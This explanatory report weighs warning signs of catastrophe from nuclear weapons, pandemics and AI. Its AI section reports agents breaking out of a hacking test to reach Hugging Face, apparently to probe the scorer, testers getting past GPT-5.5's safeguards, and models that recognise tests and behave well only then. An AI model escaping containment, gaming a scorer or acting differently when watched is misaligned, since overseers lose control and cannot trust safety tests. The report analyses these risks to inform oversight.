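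In 2025 Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests (Lewis and Stein, 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). Robert Floyd, who heads the preparatory organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, warned in an interview with Kommersant that a test by one major power could set off a "domino effect". Russia has said it would follow an American test with its own.

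The network might not detect a small or muffled explosion. US officials accuse China of testing in secret, which China denies. A country can hide a test by "decoupling" it, or setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity that weakens the shock. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives to learn how to detect such tests. Even a confirmed test might be weak evidence of approaching war. The median participant in the 2024 survey would not change their estimate after a North Korean test, and tests by other states had only a small effect.

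Of the warning signs that outsiders can see, crises leave the least time to act. In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought for 88 hours, attacking each other with drones and missiles for the first time, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). A crisis that short leaves no time to build a communications network or negotiate a treaty, so governments need those beforehand. Within hours, they can lower alert levels, keep forces apart and talk to each other.

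Outsiders can measure almost nothing about AI in nuclear command systems. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and in Shenzhen Trump said that he and Xi agreed on the value of guardrails for AI. Neither statement gives anyone a way to check what the systems do. A promise of human control also doesn't rule out software filtering the warnings that reach the person in charge, and that filtering could matter as much as who gives the order.

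### The Doomsday Clock

On 27 January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has been since the Bulletin introduced it in 1947. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board sets the clock in consultation with a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates.

The Doomsday Clock combines several dangers, so it could move closer to midnight in a year when the risk of nuclear war fell. For the 2026 setting, the board cited climate change, AI and disinformation as well as expiring nuclear treaties, according to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026).

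Nobody can convert the Doomsday Clock's setting into a probability. The board that sets the clock doesn't define midnight by a number of deaths or a date, so no outcome could show that a setting was wrong. The clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight at the end of the Cold War, according to the Associated Press's *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026). It was 12 times as far from midnight then as it is today, but that doesn't mean the risk is now 12 times as high. In the past few years the board has also switched from minutes to seconds to reflect how fast the world is changing, so a four-minute move in 1990 is hard to compare with a four-second move now.

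The clock is also too slow to serve as an early warning. It stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis, which began and ended between two settings. The statement that accompanies each setting is more useful than the setting itself, because the board lists the events behind its decision and readers can judge how much each one matters.

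## What raises or lowers the risk of a catastrophic pandemic, and what warns of it?

Researchers can study centuries of epidemics, whereas there have been hardly any nuclear attacks. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled a record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They left out later epidemics largely because vaccines and effective treatments ended many of them, and they wanted to know how diseases behave without those interventions.

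### Four centuries of epidemics

Marani and colleagues calculated the intensity of the 182 epidemics with known durations and death tolls, defined as deaths per year as a share of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed 5.7 people per thousand per year. Covid-19 killed about 0.33 per thousand per year in its first 72 weeks, by official counts.

Except among the mildest epidemics, intensity follows a heavy-tailed power law. Epidemics ten times as intense are only about five times as rare, so they account for roughly twice as many expected deaths. If this pattern continues beyond the largest events on record, most expected deaths from future pandemics will come from ones worse than the 1918 pandemic.

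At the rate new epidemics appeared between 2000 and 2019, a pandemic as intense as Covid-19 would occur about once in 59 years, and one as intense as the 1918 flu about once in 400. But Covid-19 would have killed more people if governments had done nothing, perhaps eight times as many, as modelling suggests for some countries. A pandemic that intense would occur once in 209 years, which still means a 38% chance of one in a hundred-year lifetime.

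The rate of severe pandemics has changed over time. Marani and colleagues estimate that around 1918, a pandemic as intense as that year's was a once-in-91-years event. New diseases emerged increasingly often between 1940 and 2000, partly because people were changing the environment and catching more infections from animals. If new diseases emerged three times as often as they do today, the expected interval between pandemics like the one in 1918 would fall from 400 years to 127.

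Extending the curve suggests that a pandemic killing a tenth of humanity would occur very roughly once every 3,000 years if the deaths fall within one year, or once every 1,000 if they are spread over five. That amounts to a 2% to 7% chance by 2100, compared with the 1% that the 2022 tournament's superforecasters gave. Their lower figure is reasonable, since the curve describes diseases that nobody could treat and such a pandemic would be at least three times as intense as the 1918 pandemic. However, Samotsvety's forecasters noted that bacteria are becoming resistant to antibiotics and that many people might refuse restrictions after their experience of Covid-19.

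### Why a natural pandemic would probably leave survivors

In a 2021 conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended the curve much further. They estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's people would now occur more often than once every 12,000 years on average, even if a vaccine or treatment became available within a year. Written records are too short to test this estimate, because at a rate of one in 12,000 years, there would be about a two-in-three chance of no such pandemic in the 5,000 years they cover.

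A pandemic that killed most people would still be far from causing extinction. The pathogen would also have to reach remote islands and research stations, infect people who were deliberately avoiding all contact, and kill the few who resist almost any infection. Spread becomes harder as the population thins out. The superforecasters' medians imply that only about one in 550 natural pandemics that killed a tenth of humanity would cause extinction. For engineered pathogens, the figure is about one in 80, presumably because a designer might remove some of the limits that evolution imposes.

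### Accidents and attacks

Researchers have few accidental or deliberate releases to count, and they disagree about whether the most important cases were releases at all. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was so similar to one from the 1950s that many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The origin of Covid-19 is still in dispute. Depending on which of these two are counted, there have been between zero and two human-caused pandemics since 1950, a rate of at most about 2.6% a year.

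Samotsvety's forecasters put the chance that an accident with a biological or chemical agent would kill over a million people in one of the next ten years at about 2.5%. Only three of them answered, giving 0.8%, 2% and 10%. The answers behind their 2.2% estimate for biological weapons were much closer together, but not necessarily based on better evidence. The base rate in one comment came partly from the siege of Caffa in 1346, when the attackers used the bodies of plague victims as weapons. Some people have speculated that this brought the Black Death to Europe.

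In a larger 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, which would be about 3% over a decade. Samotsvety's two figures add up to more than that, even though its death threshold is ten times higher.

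The experts also said how certain developments in AI would change their estimates.

| Condition | Yearly risk (median expert) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of 322 advanced questions written by 57 virologists, according to IFP, a US think tank. Most survey participants thought AI would not match the top team on it until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so within months, in April 2025.

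The 1.5% figure is not a reliable estimate of the current yearly risk. The experts' median risk estimate was higher if AI passed a written test than if AI enabled half of all amateurs to make a virus, even though the second outcome would be much more direct evidence of danger. Separate medians can conflict like this, but some experts may also have taken a high score as a sign of wider changes that hadn't happened by the time o3 achieved one. A different group of forecasters, surveyed after o3's result, also gave a median of 0.3% for a similar event.

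### The novice trial

A written test can't measure whether AI helps people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that studied this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that modelled parts of building a virus. Half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other half had only the internet.

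Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not significantly on any of them, and more of them reached 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

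So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models give novices a very large benefit, but they are compatible with a moderate benefit or none.

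Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. Other features may have made AI look less useful than it would be to an attacker. Participants had only four hours of training in using it and eight weeks to work, while a determined group could keep trying for longer. The participants were also novices, and trained biologists might gain more from AI because they are better at spotting a model's mistakes.

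Newer models may give different results, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. Some participants struggled because the models gave them incorrect technical information, which newer models may do less often. Others lacked practical skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and improved written answers may not help much with those. Only another trial could show how much newer models help.

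Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters before the results came out. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

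The forecasters also said that if 25% of people with AI succeeded in a repeat of the trial with newer models, compared with 5% of those without, their median risk estimate would rise to 0.7%. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 one.

A repeated trial would be a better indicator than a written test, and models haven't already passed it, but it would be slow. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published the results the following February, so a government relying on such trials would always be learning about older models. Written tests are much quicker and can show which models need a trial. In February 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, announced that the European Commission had chosen it to develop new biology tests for AI.

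### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders by checking who the customer is and whether the order looks suspicious. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts considered a law requiring this screening in major economies, along with requirements that AI developers keep their most advanced models proprietary and make their safeguards harder to bypass. They estimated that these measures together would lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. The combined figure doesn't show how much of that reduction would come from screening.

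A useful indicator is the share of synthetic DNA orders that go to companies that screen them, ideally confirmed by outside auditors. A fall in this share would mean that a safeguard had weakened, whether or not anyone was planning an attack, so it could give years of warning. However, raising the share from 80% to 90% doesn't halve the risk if a rejected customer can order from a company that doesn't screen. The last few companies to adopt screening therefore matter most, which is a reason to prefer a legal requirement to a voluntary scheme.

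### Animals and patients

Outbreaks in animals can warn of a natural pandemic months or years ahead, but most never lead to one. H5N1 bird flu has infected people repeatedly since 1997 without starting a pandemic, so another infected farm is weak evidence that one is coming. A cluster of cases in people who had no contact with animals would be much stronger evidence, because it would suggest that the virus was spreading between people. That warning would come later, perhaps only weeks before the virus reached other countries.

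Clinics can miss a new disease because they depend on people feeling ill enough to seek help, and because the standard laboratory test, PCR, looks for pathogens chosen in advance. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a research group at SecureBio, is especially concerned about "stealth" pathogens, such as a hypothetical virus that resembles HIV but spreads faster. Such a virus could infect a large share of the population before doctors noticed anything unusual.

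### How many people are infected before the alarm?

Metagenomic sequencing can find pathogens that nobody was looking for. A laboratory reads short fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software searches them for signs of danger, such as a sequence that becomes steadily more common. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021) proposed doing this with sewage and waterways around the world. It cites a 2013 polio outbreak in Israel, which officials detected in sewage and stopped with mass vaccination before any child was paralysed. That programme tested only for polio, but sequencing could check for all pathogens at once.

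The difficulty is that a new virus makes up a tiny part of what is in sewage. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, used data from earlier studies to estimate the cost of detecting one. In the more favourable of two Californian data sets, if 1% of people caught SARS-CoV-2 in a week, about 0.000024% of the fragments came from the virus. Suppose an alarm requires 100 fragments. These accumulate as infections do, so to have 100 by the time 1% of people have been infected, a laboratory must read

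100 ÷ 0.00000024 ≈ 420 million fragments a week

It must read a hundred times as many to raise the alarm when only 0.01% of people have been infected. The table shows the estimated yearly cost for one site.

| Data used | Alarm by 1% infected | Alarm by 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| California, more favourable | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| California, less favourable | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
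| Ohio | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |
| California, more favourable, enriched for known viruses | $69,100 | $69,100 |

Costs usually rise less than a hundredfold because larger machines read each fragment more cheaply. Nobody can quote a reliable general price because data sets differ so much. The differences probably reflect how much other water enters the sewers and how each laboratory prepares its samples. Enrichment, which picks out fragments of viruses on a prepared list, makes detection much cheaper but may miss a virus that isn't on the list.

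Rice (2024), in *NAO Cost Estimate*, derived a more general formula that includes the delay between taking a sample and getting a result. For frequent sampling, it is approximately

share infected at the alarm = (r + β) × K × e^(rd) ÷ (b × n)

Here r is the epidemic's daily growth rate, β is the daily rate at which people recover, K is the number of fragments needed for an alarm, d is the delay in days, b is the strength of the virus's signal in the samples, and n is the number of fragments read per day. Doubling the sequencing halves the share infected, but delay increases it exponentially. If infections double every four days, a seven-day delay turns 1% infected into 3.4%. Sampling weekly instead of daily raises the share infected by only about 13% if the total amount of sequencing stays the same. Because samples vary by chance, Rice expects that a 95% chance of detection by the target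 would take 1.5 to 3 times as much sequencing as the formula implies.

Nasal swabs contain much more of a respiratory virus than sewage does, but each covers only one person. If 0.1% of people are shedding a virus, swabbing 1,000 people at random has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and swabbing 3,000 has a 95% chance. A simulator from the NAO projects that, with a budget of about $1 million a year, swabs would be about twice as sensitive as sewage for a virus that sheds like SARS-CoV-2. Its developers warn that they know many of the inputs only to within a factor of ten.

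Airports are a good place to look for a virus from abroad. IFP proposes spending $44 million a year on swabs at 20 US airports, which it estimates would detect a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travellers had caught it. Sequencing aircraft sewage at six airports would cost $10 million and detect the virus before 0.04% of air travellers had caught it. Both percentages come from simulations and refer to travellers rather than the whole population.

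### Sequencing in 2026

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) receives data from about 1,500 sewage sites, but mainly on pathogens chosen in advance. Untargeted sequencing is much rarer. Lungfish (2026), a research project, reported weekly sampling and sequencing at 30 sites in 11 states.

SecureBio (2026) reported in March that CASPER, its network with other research groups, had found measles in sewage 21 times. One detection came from a single case among more than a million people. Nobody knows how many other cases the network missed, so these detections don't establish how reliably it would detect a new virus. Its fastest warning so far reached a local health partner seven days after sampling. SecureBio sees a way to reduce that to five days, and eventually to three with heavy investment. If infections were doubling every four days, cutting the delay from seven days to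 three would halve the number of people infected before the warning.

SecureBio has also collected more than 16,000 nasal swabs in Boston, about three-quarters of them during the latest respiratory season. If that season lasted six months, it collected roughly 500 swabs a week. At that rate, a week's swabs would have a 95% chance of including someone shedding a virus if about 0.6% of people were shedding it.

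Much of the money comes from philanthropy. Open Philanthropy is the NAO's main funder and gave it $3 million to expand its sequencing. In March, SecureBio was still raising money to speed up its warnings. Grimm writes in *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing* that no US government programme uses metagenomic sequencing at scale. The president's 2026 budget included plans for a CDC "Biothreat Radar Detection System", and IFP wants the system to centre on sequencing, with up to $100 million a year in federal money. Unclear evidence on cost and performance is one obstacle to such investment, according to RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*. For example, estimates of the cost of detecting the same virus in sewage at one site range from $2 million to more than $1 billion a year.

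## What raises or lowers the risk from AI, and what warns of it?

There has been no AI catastrophe from which to estimate a base rate, whereas epidemics have a long record and nuclear weapons have at least produced close calls. AI also changes too quickly for past accidents to be much of a guide. People tracking whether the risk is growing mostly watch how fast AI improves.

### The speed of progress

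In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity, under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe (median expert) | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
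|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the risk five times as high over the century and about twelve times as high up to 2030. It also raises AI's share of all global catastrophic risk this century, which the median expert put at about 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress is dangerous because it leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to impose protections, so they doubted that the risk was what Ord calls "sharp".

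The language models on the AIRO dashboard made a similar forecast over a shorter period. Each predicted the highest score any AI would reach by March 2027 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the group's estimate of the risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own prediction. That would raise the dashboard's main figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

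These forecasts don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by the same factor. A world with rapid progress might also have fiercer competition between developers, for example, and a law that slowed progress might leave that competition in place.

### Competition, misuse, alignment and regulation

In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts judged competition between developers or states to be as severe a risk as dangerous AI capabilities. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if existing practices continued. The study's threshold for catastrophic harm was fairly low. With pragmatic safeguards, the estimate fell below 10%. The estimate for the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks stayed above 10% even with safeguards, which suggests that the experts thought misuse was harder to control than competition.

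One sign of competition is how closely rivals follow the leader. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said its V4 model was three to six months behind the best models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). With a gap that short, a leading company that stopped to fix a safety problem could soon lose its lead.

Alignment, the extent to which AI systems do what their developers intend, is harder to track. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026. This measures effort, which a company might increase because the problem turned out to be worse than expected.

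Regulation is also an ambiguous sign, because governments may act only once they are alarmed. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

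AI could also contribute to a lasting dystopia without killing many people. The median LEAP expert gave about a one-in-four chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Experts who expected more democracies to become authoritarian argued that AI improves the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

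### Six candidate canaries

The table shows six possible warning signs. Their readings come from different months of 2026, and AI has improved since the earlier ones.

| Indicator | Reading | What it would warn of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | At least 16 hours (May) | AI that can complete long projects alone | Mostly tidy software tasks |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 167 (September) | Faster progress than expected | Unclear what each point is worth |
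| Automation of AI research | Anthropic's progress about twice as fast as before (October) | Less time to respond to any danger | Developers hold the data |
| Cyber evaluations | GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack | Attacks on infrastructure | Ability alone doesn't determine harm |
| Awareness of being tested | No standard measure | Unreliable safety tests | Awareness may leave no visible sign |
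| Unauthorised actions | Several break-ins by AI agents | Loss of control | Ambiguous, and dependent on disclosure |

For the first two, a departure from the trend matters more than the level. Nearly everyone expects the scores to rise, whether or not they expect a catastrophe, so a rise at the usual pace is weak evidence of danger.

### Measuring AI by the length of a task

METR researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes.

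*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last figure has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit. That interval spans nearly four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace of one doubling every four months.

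Increasing the time horizon by the same factor is not always equally difficult, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. AI progress could therefore speed up or slow down while the line on METR's chart stays straight.

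In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic. A computer can score all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and mistakes have serious consequences in very few of them. He also considers METR's group of human testers too small and unrepresentative.

Data from real work support part of this criticism. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The task length at which they succeeded half the time was therefore probably two or three hours, compared with the 16 or more that METR measured for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

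OpenAI's figures support Naam's claim about the length of tasks agents can manage more clearly than his claim about how fast that length is growing. In March, the agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Since they did better on tasks twice as long, the length they could manage at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Naam's comparison uses an 80% success rate, at which progress since June was much slower.

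In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. This is some reassurance about AI taking over AI research, since researchers also need judgement to choose what to study.

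### Is progress accelerating?

The Epoch Capabilities Index depends less on any single set of tasks. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. AIRO's median forecast for the best score in March 2027 was 176.

It is hard to judge how much those nine points would matter. *General capability and capabilities generally* argues that test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. A small increase in score might bring a large change in what a model can do, or almost none. This also makes it hard to tell whether progress is accelerating, because that requires comparing the sizes of such increases.

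Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, but those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both subjects, so developers can easily train models on them by trial and error. Progress may not have sped up as much in other areas. METR's original tasks are also weighted toward these subjects, so a rise in both the index and the time horizon is weaker evidence than a rise in two independent measures would be.

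### AI research done by AI

If AI speeds up the development of better AI, every other warning leaves less time to respond. If a safety law takes two years to pass and AI progress has doubled in speed, AI will advance as far in those two years as it once would have in four. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), calls this acceleration the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability.

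The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on its own version of the Epoch index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that the overall pace of progress had about doubled, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* On those central estimates, progress without the extra help from AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

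METR also gave reasons why the doubling might be exaggerated, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the apparent acceleration would be a return to normal.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, estimating in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because faster work by individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code to run finished models. People still have to do or correct much of the work, and the slowest parts can delay the rest.

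METR has also compared AI with people on cost. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. AI is cheaper below that budget and people are cheaper above it. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where human contributors had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The best model, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. The training was already highly optimised when the models started, so they might contribute more to newer research problems.

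### Tests of hacking, and models that recognise a test

The UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. The result was a warning about misuse because OpenAI released a version of the model to the public, with safeguards to make it refuse dangerous requests. The institute's testers found a way around those safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version, Transformer reports.

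Harm also depends on how well targets defend themselves, which reported losses help measure. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. LEAP's median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. A rise well above the slow forecast would suggest that attackers were improving faster than defenders, but these losses come largely from fraud, so they are a poor measure of the risk of a single devastating attack.

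A model that recognises a test could make any of these results misleading. Suppose a model would behave dangerously in 10% of real situations, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in all of those. Testers would see dangerous behaviour only 1% of the time. To detect whether a model recognises tests, they can look for remarks about testing in its written reasoning, or ask it to tell test transcripts from real ones. But if the remarks become less frequent, the model could be recognising fewer tests or just no longer mentioning them. Testers can partly check for this by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use.

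### How indicators wear out

Most of the tasks behind METR's original chart took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR expanded the set in January. By May, about four months later, Claude Mythos Preview had reached tasks of about 16 hours, the upper limit of what the new set could measure, and Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* notes METR's caution that results at that level are noisy.

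Longer tasks cost more because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists attempt each one would take 3,200 hours and cost upwards of a million dollars. With the horizon doubling every four months, those tasks would let METR keep measuring for only four months after the horizon reaches 16 hours. A set that lasted two years would need tasks about 64 times as long as 16 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work each. At the same hourly cost, timing people on 50 of them would cost over $30 million and take at least six months.

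Sarma and colleagues find that scores on leading AI tests often reach their ceiling within two years of the tests' release. Some tests fail sooner because their answers leak into models' training data. The researchers recommend tests with new questions every month, and secret questions under strict access controls. Such tests would resist leaks but still become too easy as models improved. An indicator of AI progress therefore needs a replacement in preparation from the start, and the two need to overlap for a time so that people can compare their results.

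### What became of the 2021 milestones

Cremer and Whittlestone's map can be used to test whether experts can choose canaries (early warning signs) years ahead. The experts they drew on had named 34 abilities that machine learning lacked. The table gives the likely status of some of these abilities in late 2026.

| Milestone | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, reading comprehension, questions about images | Reached | Everyday use of chatbots |
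| Mathematical reasoning | Reached | Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 |
| Estimating uncertainty | Reached for near-term events | Parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench in July 2026 |
| Causal reasoning, common sense | Disputed | Good answers, but no agreement on how far they reflect understanding |
| Flexible memory, continual learning | Disputed | Systems can store and consult notes, but generally don't keep learning as people do |
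| Choosing the right measure of success | Not reached | No useful tests among those that AI designed for METR |
| Conscious perception | Unknown | No agreed test |

The three candidate canaries did not give a usable warning. Cremer and Whittlestone had expected AI to acquire the ability to recombine parts of an input before grammar and mathematical reasoning. AI now has both of the later abilities, and these were easier to see than the first, for which nobody noted a date. Models may have acquired that first ability unnoticed, or they may have reached the later ones by another route.

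Flexible memory is a slightly different case, because people still dispute whether AI has it or the continual learning that was supposed to follow. The map's link between the two may be correct. But AI has meanwhile learned to carry out hours of programming work, and anyone who waited for flexible memory before paying attention would have missed that progress.

Cremer and Whittlestone also sketched a narrower example about election manipulation. They supposed that people stop talking to automated accounts once they realise no human is there, so better language ability in AI would warn that manipulation was becoming easier. This milestone was easy to recognise when chatbots became fluent. A canary seems to work better when it tracks an obstacle that would-be manipulators already face than when it tracks a component of general intelligence. Fluent chatbots are evidence that manipulation has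 become easier, but showing that anyone had swung an election would take separate evidence.

### Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test was supposed to isolate the agents, but hundreds of them joined the attack and communicated on an unauthorised message board. METR investigated and concluded in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked. AI agents were involved in several other hacking incidents that year. In one, OpenAI agents hijacked a German website, according to a news report that Scribner (2026) links to in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

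Some people see these incidents as precursors of a loss of control. According to Scribner, AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The July agents worked together to get past their restrictions and into another company's systems. Their apparent interest in the scorer is also worrying, because a more capable system that pursued a high score instead of the task its developers intended could do much more damage.

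Others see the July attack as a failure of containment, a familiar problem in computing. In 1988 a student's experimental program spread across the early internet much faster than he intended and disabled thousands of computers, though it had no aims. The July agents were attempting a hacking test when they hacked something they shouldn't have, so the obvious remedy is better isolation. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published before the attack, judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control.

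Incidents like these are fairly likely under both explanations, so they are only weak evidence for either. Suppose, for illustration, that such incidents had a 90% chance of happening in 2026 if AI is on course for a catastrophic loss of control, and a 60% chance if it is not, because companies run so many agents and isolation sometimes fails. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and someone who previously put the risk at 5% would raise it to about 7%. A ratio of 10 or more would be hard to defend, because it would require such incidents to be unlikely when AI is not on course for a catastrophic loss of control.

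The incidents are better evidence about developers' controls than about what AI systems would do with greater abilities. They show that a leading company could fail to contain its own agents. That matters whichever explanation is right, because a dangerous system would probably begin by escaping in the same way. If the problem is poor isolation, incidents should become rarer as developers improve it. It would be much stronger evidence of a coming loss of control if agents got past well-designed isolation, hid their actions from monitors or kept operating after an attempt to shut them down.

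A count of incidents can also rise just because people use more agents. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use, valued at list prices, rose by 62% between September and October 2026. The number of incidents per million hours of agent activity would be a better indicator, but only the developers know how many hours their agents run.

### Who can see the warning signs

Sarma and colleagues identify four gaps in monitoring in a review that language models drafted under human direction. The field lacks forecasts that people can already check against outcomes, tests that are hard to max out or game, continuous tracking of what AI systems can do, and independent checks on the models behind influential forecasts. If AI could transform the world before 2030, yearly assessments would be too slow.

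They also think developers are best placed to measure how far AI is automating AI research, because outsiders would have to infer it from indirect signs. But a company that was the only one to publish its figures might help competitors, attract regulators or damage its reputation. The review suggests that companies should agree on common measures, either voluntarily or through arrangements governments help organise.

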